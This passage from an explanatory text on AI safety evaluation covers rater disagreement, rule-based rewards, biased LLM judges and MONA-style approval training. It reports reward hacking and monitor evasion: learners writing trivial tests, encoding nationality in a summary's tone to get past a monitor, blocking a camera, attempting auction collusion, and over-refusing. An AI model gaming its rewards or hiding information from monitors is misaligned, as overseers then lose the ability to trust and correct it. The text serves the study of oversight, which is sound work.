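In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label the BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models labelled 10% to 20% of the answers differently. The researchers estimate that a new human team could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the roughly 30,000 labels in the smaller BeaverTails dataset. This estimate extrapolates from AI raters and one category of harm, but the crowd workers' own disagreement rate of 18% makes it plausible.

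Raters disagree for different reasons, and adding more raters won't remove all of them. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a set of conversations between people and a chatbot, rated for safety by a deliberately diverse group. According to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India judged the 990 conversations in the larger version, giving about 72 answers to each question. A smaller version has 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people and labelled by safety experts.

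For each rater in the smaller version, Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple model that predicts the rater's labels from topics and behaviour in the conversation. They compared these models with one trained on the experts' labels and found that some raters had misunderstood the task, a problem that better instructions would fix. These raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's last answer.

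Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject after an offensive remark or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these answers safe, but the rules left this unclear, and a person could reasonably think that a chatbot should object to the remark.

Raters' safety judgements sometimes differed by age or education. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot later kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters judged unsafe and raters with a high school education or less judged safe. These examples do not show how large such differences usually are, and Oesterling and colleagues warn against using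 group differences to predict an individual's view.

The usual remedy for disagreement among raters is a majority vote, which is sensible when the disagreement comes from careless mistakes. But if 70 raters accept the Everest answer and 53 object, the label is "safe", and a model trained on that label gets no information about the objections. The BeaverTails team acknowledges that its crowd workers had similar cultural backgrounds, so their good agreement could partly reflect a shared outlook.

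### From crowd workers to written principles

Developers began using language models to judge answers partly because human labels are slow to revise. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. Some crowd workers favoured answers about self-harm that included the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Correcting such a preference can require buying a whole new set of labels.

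In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained a chatbot without human labels for harm, using a short list of principles that they called a constitution. The language model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and learned from the rewritten versions. It then compared pairs of answers, and its choices replaced crowd workers' judgements of harm in RLHF. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The researchers wanted to make the values behind the training easier to inspect and to avoid collecting new labels whenever those values changed.

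A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" still leaves the model to decide what harm is, as Mu and colleagues point out. They replaced broad principles with statements that a grader, another language model, can mark as true or false. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it criticises the user's morals. The grader gives a probability φᵢ that each statement is true. The training program multiplies each probability by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to the score from a reward model that considers only helpfulness:

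total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, and the weights are 2 for refusing, −1 for lecturing and −4 for giving criminal instructions. The middle columns show the grader's probabilities.

| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Refuses | Lectures | Gives instructions | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, polite refusal | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.90 |
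| Refusal with a lecture | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.02 |
| Instructions given openly | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| The same instructions in a story | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.62 |

Under the rules, the polite refusal earns more reward than the lecture, and either refusal earns more than open criminal instructions. But the grader fails to detect the instructions in the story, so that answer earns the highest reward. The training therefore teaches the chatbot to break the rule against criminal instructions, even though the rule is correct.

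A rule like this is partly an external criterion, because its text stays fixed during training and people can inspect it as easily as the kitchen robot's distance rule. Checking whether an answer contains an apology is about as easy as checking a distance, but it still takes judgement to decide whether an answer is judgemental or whether a story contains usable instructions. Somebody also has to decide which requests the chatbot should refuse, and Mu and colleagues assume that the people concerned have already agreed on this.

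The grader's quality matters a great deal. On 518 answers that researchers had labelled by hand to tune the grader's instructions, the smallest grader judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%. A chatbot trained with the rules scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained only for helpfulness. The human labels had apparently made the chatbot trained on them refuse too much.

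Long lists of rules are also difficult to use because many of the rules won't apply to a given answer. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of an animal protection rule in a conversation about cybercrime. Its grader outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the answer follows the rule, and the score is the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If an irrelevant rule gets only 3% for "yes" and 2% for "no", the score is 0.01 and the rule hardly counts. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for both words would have given a misleading 60%.

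Developers still use written rules in training. In deliberative alignment, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a model learns to reason about the relevant safety policies before it answers, and a reward model filters the examples it learns from. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a grader follows written guidelines to score both the model's reasoning and its final answer. The grader's scores were closer to those of human raters when it used the guidelines. This is useful evidence, although the guidelines and the raters may have agreed from the start.

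Written guidelines also influence human raters. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,372 comments from people who rated AI-generated images, and found that the guidelines affected which images they flagged and the moral reasons they gave. Raters marked an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint as violent 28 times and as not harmful 4 times. Several explained that others might mistake the paint for blood. Raters also found images more harmful to other people than to themselves, so their ratings depend on whose harm they are asked about.

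### A new definition of safety, but the same verdicts

A developer who changes a written rule expects the grader's verdicts to change with it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with 13 AI judges. Professional raters had labelled the prompts by topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any definition of safety.

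The judges were about as accurate with their standard definition as with no definition. The researchers then tried two others. The first treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. The second treated even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find support for self-harm. In a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, these definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

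This seems to happen because the judges learned a definition of safety in their own training, which the word "safe" triggers, and not because they cannot follow instructions. When the researchers declared that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified every sports prompt correctly, although some, including the Claude models, misclassified prompts with truly dangerous content. When the researchers kept the two unusual definitions but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts.

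This limits what a developer can learn by changing the rule but keeping the same judge. Suppose a bank trains a chatbot with an AI judge and then tests it with the same judge and a stricter policy on financial advice. The judge may still apply much the same criterion as before. Statements like those of Mu and colleagues may be less prone to this problem, because they are about whether an answer contains an apology and don't use the word "safe". Alloula and colleagues' experiment with neutral class names gives some support to this.

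### Judges that disagree

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues asked six AI judges the same questions about each answer. One set of answers dealt with regulated advice and automated decisions, such as visas and credit scores, and the other with violence, crime and similar dangers. The table gives the English results, including Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

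| Question for the judges | Regulated advice: agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the answer refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |

For regulated advice, the judges' safety labels matched no more often than expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while most of the other judges rarely labelled them unsafe. Developers who chose different judges would train very different chatbots.

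The same judge could change its verdict when the wording changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave matching safety verdicts about 80% of the time across six languages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 78% of the time across ten rewritten versions of each answer. Gemini once called a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe although it lacked the same warning. Some of the changes may have been justified, because some rewrites made the answer more confident or more cautious, and a confident prediction of someone's credit score could reasonably count as less safe than a hedged one. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

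Comparing judges from different model families can reveal such problems. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used one judge from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family to label answers from 21 models. The two judges' labels largely matched on how often a model refused harmless requests, but often differed on whether it had helped with harmful ones.

Refusal rates are a poor substitute for measuring harmful help, which is harder to do. Across the 21 models, refusing harmless requests had almost no relation to helping with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless requests in one benchmark and still gave harmful help in 12% of the cases that tested for it. Because the judges agreed about refusals, a developer who reported only those would have a reliable measurement but would learn little from it about danger.

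### Judges that grade their own work

An AI judge can also favour the answers it wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on tasks where a program could check the right verdict. They looked only at answers that had failed a requirement, and calculated

self-preference = wrongly passed share of the judge's own failures / wrongly passed share of other models' failures

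A judge's self-preference is the share of its own failures that it passes, divided by the share of other models' failures that it passes. The second share leaves out other models from the judge's family. A judge that passes 6% of its own failures and 3% of other models' failures has a self-preference of 2, and a judge that passes the same share of each has a self-preference of 1.

On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97% of the time, but its self-preference score was about 20, compared with 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below 1 for a few judges. A judge can therefore be accurate overall and still have a serious fault in the cases that matter when a model grades its own training. One possible reason for self-preference is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands it again when checking the code.

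On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with rules written by people, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Rules about communication and about referring people to emergency care were more vulnerable than rules about factual accuracy. The researchers had no program to supply the right verdict, so they used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families. Each judge came from the same family as at least one tested model, so the measured bias is probably smaller than the true bias.

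A judge with this bias gives a developer too favourable a view of the model it came from. The standard remedy is a panel of judges from different model families. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five had equal or better accuracy and less self-preference, but some bias remained. A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. Suppose that three judges each miss 10% of unsafe answers. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%, but if they all miss the same answers, it still misses 10%. Alloula and colleagues note that the major developers' definitions of safety have much in common, so judges from rival companies can make the same mistakes. Disagreement among these judges is a useful sign that a verdict is uncertain, but their agreement is weaker evidence that it is right.

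### Human spot checks and held-out audits

People can check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts, as the researchers did with the 518 answers for the rule-based grader. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cautions that using language models to evaluate language models adds uncertainty unless human judgement or success at a real task anchors the results.

Spot checks catch common errors but often miss rare ones. If the judge is wrong about one answer in 20, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 is a dangerous one that the judge lets through, the same sample has only a 26% chance of including any. Reviewers can improve the odds by concentrating on cases where AI judges disagree, but they will then see few of the cases that all the judges miss. Reviewers also need to recognise the danger themselves, and training can teach a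 model to write wrong answers that convince them.

Another safeguard is to keep some tests out of the training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved the models' scores on this test but not their behaviour in separate audits. Without the audits, the developers could have mistaken the higher scores for a general change in behaviour.

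Training worked better when it looked less like the test. In one version, the model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, and its misbehaviour in the test's fictional dilemmas fell to almost zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. These results give some support to teaching a model the reasons behind a rule, since the model had to apply what it learned to a different kind of situation.

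A held-out audit can detect training that fits one test too closely, but not a danger that its designers left out. If the audit uses the same AI judge as the training, it may repeat that judge's mistakes on new questions. An audit is also no longer separate from training once developers use it to choose between models. A team that trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best audit score is selecting for the audit, even if no audit question entered the training data.

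## Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

Developers can use a held-out audit to look for unwanted behaviour after a model has learned it. They can also try to remove the reason for learning it. Most reinforcement learners maximise a total of future rewards, so a step that achieves nothing now can still lead to reward later. The bird in Road Runner let the coyote kill it because it could then collect more birdseed. If the learner instead maximised only the reward for its current step, given by an overseer who judged whether that step was a sensible way to proceed, dying would earn it nothing. This is the best argument for training on an overseer's judgement, because the overseer can block a bad plan without recognising it, as long as some necessary step in the plan looks worse than the alternatives.

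### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano, who also worked on the backflip experiment, set out the idea in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. In it, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, a goal-directed agent looks for moves that win, whereas Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would think are good. Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions can therefore be no better than the weaker player, Arthur or Hugh, could recognise.

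The limit may be higher than it sounds. Arthur only predicts the ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a second. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Billions of these decisions could make the program a much stronger player than Hugh.

Arthur's choice depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Suppose instead that Hugh still gives 1 to the best action, but gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour. Driving across then has an expected rating of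 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and the detour has about 0.90, so Arthur takes the detour. Christiano recommends the second kind of rating, which reflects how bad the possible outcomes are.

### What MONA removes

Christiano's essay is about how an agent chooses its actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turns the idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training credits an action only with the reward it receives at that step. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer, when setting that reward, considers how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

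At step t, ordinary training looks for the action that maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[ γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … ]

MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(sₜ, aₜ) + r_A(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer's forecast replaces everything inside the square brackets, and removing those terms is the same as setting γ to 0.

The kitchen robot, for example, could hang a towel over the overseer's camera and then hurry without getting any "unsafe" verdicts. This example assumes that neither of the first steps below earns an immediate reward, that γ is 1, and that the overseer gives the same approval under both methods.

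| First step | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary total | MONA total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hang a towel over the camera | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pick up the next plate | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

Approval alone doesn't stop the ordinary learner, because the later reward outweighs it. The MONA learner picks up the plate. The overseer only had to see less point in the towel than in picking up a plate, without guessing what the towel was for.

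Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of plan multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and it is multi-step if at least two steps were necessary. They prove that a MONA learner has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by making a single step look better than it is, for example by flattering a user in one answer. They argue that a single step is easier to judge than a long plan and gives the learner fewer ways to interfere with the judging, provided the designer keeps the steps small.

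### Three experiments with an independent check

In each of the three main experiments, the ordinary learner and the MONA learner received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. An AI judge scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward rose with the number of the model's own tests it passed and fell by 0.002 points per character.

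The unwanted strategy was to write correct tests that almost any code would pass. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged, which took eight fewer characters than sorting it and gained it 0.016 points. The MONA learner's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary learner scored higher on self-written tests, but the MONA learner did much better on held-out tests. A language model also wrote the held-out tests, but the researchers kept only problems for which at least half of 20 generated solutions behaved alike.

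In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. An AI monitor penalised any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't. The researchers generated the data so that cash flow predicted the label 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.4 points per decision (0.7 − 0.3).

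The ordinary learner scored almost perfectly, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The learner had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it noted a very low debt-to-income ratio if she was Welsh and very little disposable income if she was English. As a check, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary learner's score fell sharply, while the MONA learner's score stayed about the same, close to the 0.4 ceiling.

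However, this result provides little evidence about the overseer's judgement. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got much the same outcome. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. MONA worked here because the reward for the decision no longer influenced how the model wrote the summary.

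The third experiment is a puzzle on a 4×4 grid, where the learner earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the intended solution uses one box. But the learner can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary learner used this trick 91.5% of the time and the intended solution 7.7% of the time. The MONA learner never used the trick and found the intended solution 99.9% of the time.

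MONA also worked when Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick, so MONA's success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering it. But the researchers had calculated the approval from a policy that solved the puzzle as intended, so the overseer was guaranteed to be right, as were the scripts that labelled robots' behaviour.

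The MONA paper also reports an inconclusive experiment in which two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The models tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but never settled on one, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### The price of relying on the overseer's foresight

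A MONA learner will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. This is a loss only when the extra reward would have come from a good plan that the overseer could not appreciate, rather than from easy tests or a blocked camera. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and later considered it brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it.

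Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the method's developers, doubts that this example is a good one, because Lee took the move seriously when he saw it and commentators could partly follow the idea. Go programs discovered some opening moves that were harder to appreciate, but even those often made sense once players looked about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. Filan suggests training a Go program with a strong amateur's evaluations as the approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would help measure how much performance the method gives up, at least for Go.

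A mathematical result gives reason to expect the learner to surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the approval for each step equals the total reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the MONA learner does at least as well as the expert. This is because the learner always picks the step that would leave the expert best placed. If the approval reflects the best possible play, the learner plays as well as possible. Lindner compares this to research, where it is easier to recognise a student's proposal as a great idea than to think of it. But the theorem assumes accurate forecasts of later reward, and a real overseer's forecasts will be worst for unfamiliar plans.

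Better forecasts could help the overseer, but some ways of providing them bring the original problem back. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, from roughly the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out plans they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the learner continues | Rules out plans whose value they cannot see |
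| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | May learn that a plan will score well, but not that it cheats |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and sees the result | The learner can nudge them into completing a bad plan |
| Lets the learner finish the task in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the learner finish the task for real | The same as ordinary training |

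The main experiments with language models used the second source. The researchers tried something like the fourth in the loan task, where a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision. The result of that decision became the approval. The learner soon wrote summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to decide based on nationality. The learner had no future self to cooperate with, but it could rely just as well on the copy's predictable reactions.

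A designer can also keep some of the ordinary objective by counting rewards over the next few steps. In the camera puzzle, this helped when the researchers added random errors to the approval, because a learner with poor guidance had to look further ahead to solve the task. But looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Looking further ahead also doesn't always earn more reward. In a small example the researchers constructed, a learner that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

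In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and for cases in which even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking.

### When the overseer approves of the wrong step

Suppose the kitchen overseer thinks the robot is hanging the towel up to dry, and gives it 3 points. MONA then trains the robot to cover the camera as reliably as it would have trained it to pick up plates. The method protects against plans that the overseer would reject or see no use in, but it still reinforces actions the overseer approves by mistake.

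Filan points out that in the test-writing experiment, a judge who cared only about correctness would score ten copies of a correct test as highly as ten varied ones. Lindner answers that equal scores would at least give the learner no incentive to write easy tests. He thinks the learner avoided them mainly because the AI judge also favoured thorough tests, although its instructions did not ask for that. The team did not try a judge that scored only correctness, so the good result may have depended on the judge's uninstructed preference for thoroughness.

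Filan also discusses the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. Suppose that a program proposes a company structure, and the overseer correctly predicts large profits but does not see that they will come from fraud. The overseer approves, and the program learns to set up the fraud one approved step at a time. The danger arises when the overseer has an intermediate amount of foresight, because one with less would see no reason to approve of the odd structure, and one with more would see the fraud.

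Lindner considers this middle position unlikely because it requires someone who is good at predicting results but bad at seeing how they come about. He concedes that a prediction market could be in that position and that there is no general way to avoid it. The position may be more common than he suggests. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI knew that users liked the new model but had not recognised that flattery was part of the reason.

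Christiano argues that approving each step tends to "fail gracefully" when the approval is mistaken. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, which Hugh will soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might instead work against its users and hide the problem. Rohin Shah makes a similar point about a program that books restaurant tables, in the discussion of a blog post also titled *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah. An inattentive overseer may approve a click on "Menu" when the right link was "Book". The overseer can then approve going back at the next step, so the program loses some time but still books the table.

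This reply is convincing for mistakes that someone notices and can undo, but weaker for a danger that the overseer misses every time. Christiano mentions that Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it. An agent that searches for high ratings could find such actions. Christiano suggests that Arthur's internal reasoning should also consist of steps that Hugh would approve of, so that Arthur never looks for errors in the ratings. But he says perhaps the most important open question is whether anyone can build a capable agent like this without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

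Heath tested imperfect approval in the camera puzzle by replacing the exact approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour or to the trick, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the learner never used the trick, but it found the intended solution only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. Heath points out that a learner that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so it is unclear whether the learned approval prevented the trick or just taught the learner very little.

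MONA depends most on the overseer when harm is delayed. If the robot leaves a hot pan at the edge of the counter and a child pulls it down an hour later, an ordinary learner with a penalty for burns could eventually connect the two events. A MONA learner could not, because the burn comes too late to count against the step that caused it, so the overseer has to foresee the burn. An overseer who reads about it in an injury log could disapprove of leaving pans there from then on. This lets outcomes influence approval, which Farquhar and colleagues warn against, but the risk seems worth taking if the robot cannot tamper with the log.

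## What the overseer's labels cannot show about the overseer's errors

An injury log helps because it records things the overseer may have misjudged. In most of the cases so far, from Atari games to chatbots, a model learns to imitate an overseer's judgements of what is dangerous. Harm can then get through because the overseer was wrong or because the model copied the overseer badly, and the two errors need different evidence.

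### Misses and copying errors

Take a case at random, such as a robot's next action or a chatbot's answer. Let H mean that it would cause harm if nobody stopped it. Let J be the overseer's verdict and B the verdict of the model that imitates the overseer, such as a Blocker or a cost model. A developer wants to know how often B passes a harmful case. In every such case, J is either "safe" or "danger", so

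P(H, B = safe) = P(H, B = safe, J = safe) + P(H, B = safe, J = danger)

Dropping a condition never makes a probability smaller. Dropping "B = safe" from the first probability on the right and "H" from the second gives

P(H, B = safe) ≤ P(H, J = safe) + P(J = danger, B = safe)

The rate of harm that gets past the model is therefore at most the overseer's miss rate plus the rate of copying errors.

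In the kitchen, the pressure sensor recorded 12 blows from the pantry door in 1,000 deliveries, and the overseer flagged none of them. Suppose that the overseer missed no other harm, and that a Blocker passes 3 deliveries that the overseer called dangerous. Then at most 1.2% + 0.3% = 1.5% of deliveries are harmful and get through. The actual rate may be lower. If the Blocker happens to stop 2 of the 12 blows through false alarms, and only 1 of the 3 deliveries it passed against the overseer's label would hurt anyone, 11 harmful deliveries get through, or 1.1%.

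Developers can estimate the copying errors from labels alone by setting some labelled cases aside and counting how often B passes what J flagged. Better labels and more training reduce these errors, as the corrections did in Road Runner, but even a perfect copy of J would leave the 1.2%.

The labels contain no information about that 1.2%. All 12 deliveries are labelled "safe", as they would be if nobody had been standing behind the door, so no calculation on the labels can distinguish the two situations. The takeover bound for driving has the same limitation because it counts misses by the driver's own standard. The missing evidence has to come from something like a sensor or a crash count. It can be collected because actions that the overseer allows go ahead, and someone can record what follows. False alarms are harder to check because a blocked action has no outcome.

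Both rates also depend on which cases come up, and those change as the learner trains. A Blocker that copies the overseer's labels well on old recordings can fail once the learner moves to an unfamiliar part of the screen.

### How many clean trials a low miss rate needs

Suppose an engineer checks n deliveries with an outside measurement and finds no harm that the overseer missed. If the true miss rate is p and the deliveries are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

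(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 deliveries a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Small tests therefore prove little about rare dangers. The safety filter lifted the pan of wax in time in all 20 trials, but it could still fail up to 14% of the time.

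The trials also have to resemble real use. Three thousand deliveries past an empty pantry provide no evidence about what happens when someone is behind the door. If the developer retrains the robot, the old trials will have tested a policy it no longer uses.

Measuring the share of harmful cases that the overseer misses takes even longer, because only harmful cases count as trials. If 20 deliveries in 1,000 are harmful, an engineer needs about 15,000 deliveries to collect 300 harmful ones. Staging the danger, for example by putting a dummy behind the door 300 times, is faster but only covers dangers that someone has thought of.

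### Why labels do not separate values from mistakes

An overseer's labels alone are not enough for a program to work out the overseer's biases and correct for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this for behaviour in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from R.

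The kitchen overseer flags the hot pan and passes the pantry door. At least three explanations fit:

| What the overseer wants | What mistakes the overseer makes |
| --- | --- |
| No injuries | Forgets about people behind doors |
| No burns, but bruises are acceptable | None |
| Injuries | Forgets about people behind doors, and always presses the wrong button |

A robot that serves the overseer's wishes should be more careful with the door if the first explanation is true, has no reason to change if the second is true, and should start hurting people if the third is true. More labels of the same kind would not help show which explanation is true.

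Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the overseer's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together. The third explanation only adds a minus sign to the wants and the planner in the first, so its program is hardly any longer. An even simpler explanation is that the overseer wants to press exactly the buttons they press, which would mean that no press is ever a mistake.

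The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call this a bias, but would call paying more for better chocolate a preference. An observer who sees only the purchases cannot tell the two apart. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs, not drawn from observation, about what people want or what counts as reasonable.

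One can object that they argue that the true explanation is long but do not prove it. A long explanation may still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. Similar reasoning would also seem to show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the starting conditions of the universe. These objections are fair, but neither affects the argument about the two minus signs.

In practice, a designer can safely assume that the overseer does not want injuries. Choosing between the first two explanations is harder, because people accept some bruises. The pressure sensor can help the designer choose only if somebody has already decided that a blow from a door counts as harm. An external criterion therefore also depends on a normative assumption, but one that is written down and that people can argue about.

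Another reply is that bias can help an observer learn what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would walk away from a hole whichever of two rewards they preferred, so their choice would not reveal their preference. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. An observer can infer the preference from this choice only if they know that the person is optimistic.

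*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an observer can detect a user's errors from the user's choices. It models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, like slot machines. If the user overlooks half of all wins on machines that pay out 80% and 60% of the time, they make the same choices, with the same probabilities, as a user who notices every win on machines that pay out 40% and 30% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user made them.

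An observer who can interfere can also run tests, such as making one machine lose many times in a row. An accurate user then switches to another machine, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts losses on a favourite machine, keeps playing it. This test does not detect a user who overlooks wins, because a forced loss looks the same to that user as to an accurate one. An engineer can test an overseer in a similar way by staging dangers. Because the engineer also knows the right verdict, this test can catch fixed blind spots as well.

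Adding overseers does not remove a bias they all share. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias into a shared part and a personal deviation. Suppose three raters add 3, 4 and 5 points to any answer that sounds confident. The shared part is 4, and the deviations are −1, 0 and 1. The raters' disagreement reveals the deviations but not the shared 4 points, which the model can absorb into its learned reward as if confidence were a real merit. AI judges' preference for their own work can cause the same problem if every judge on a panel comes from the same model family.

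Training moves the model in the direction of the raters' bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who tend to prefer answers that agree with the user over answers that are true. In an idealised version of training, whether the chatbot becomes more or less agreeable depends only on whether the raters favour or disfavour agreement. Balancing the prompts politically would not fix this bias, because the raters can favour agreement with users on both sides.

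### When the overseer sees only part of what happens

Even an unbiased overseer can miss what is out of sight. For example, a simulated hand that OpenAI trained in 2017 seemed to be grasping an object when seen from the camera's angle, but was not. An overseer gives the same label to actions that look the same, so more labels based on the same camera view could not have helped. Engineers fixed this by adding white lines to the scene, which made a real grasp look different from an apparent one.

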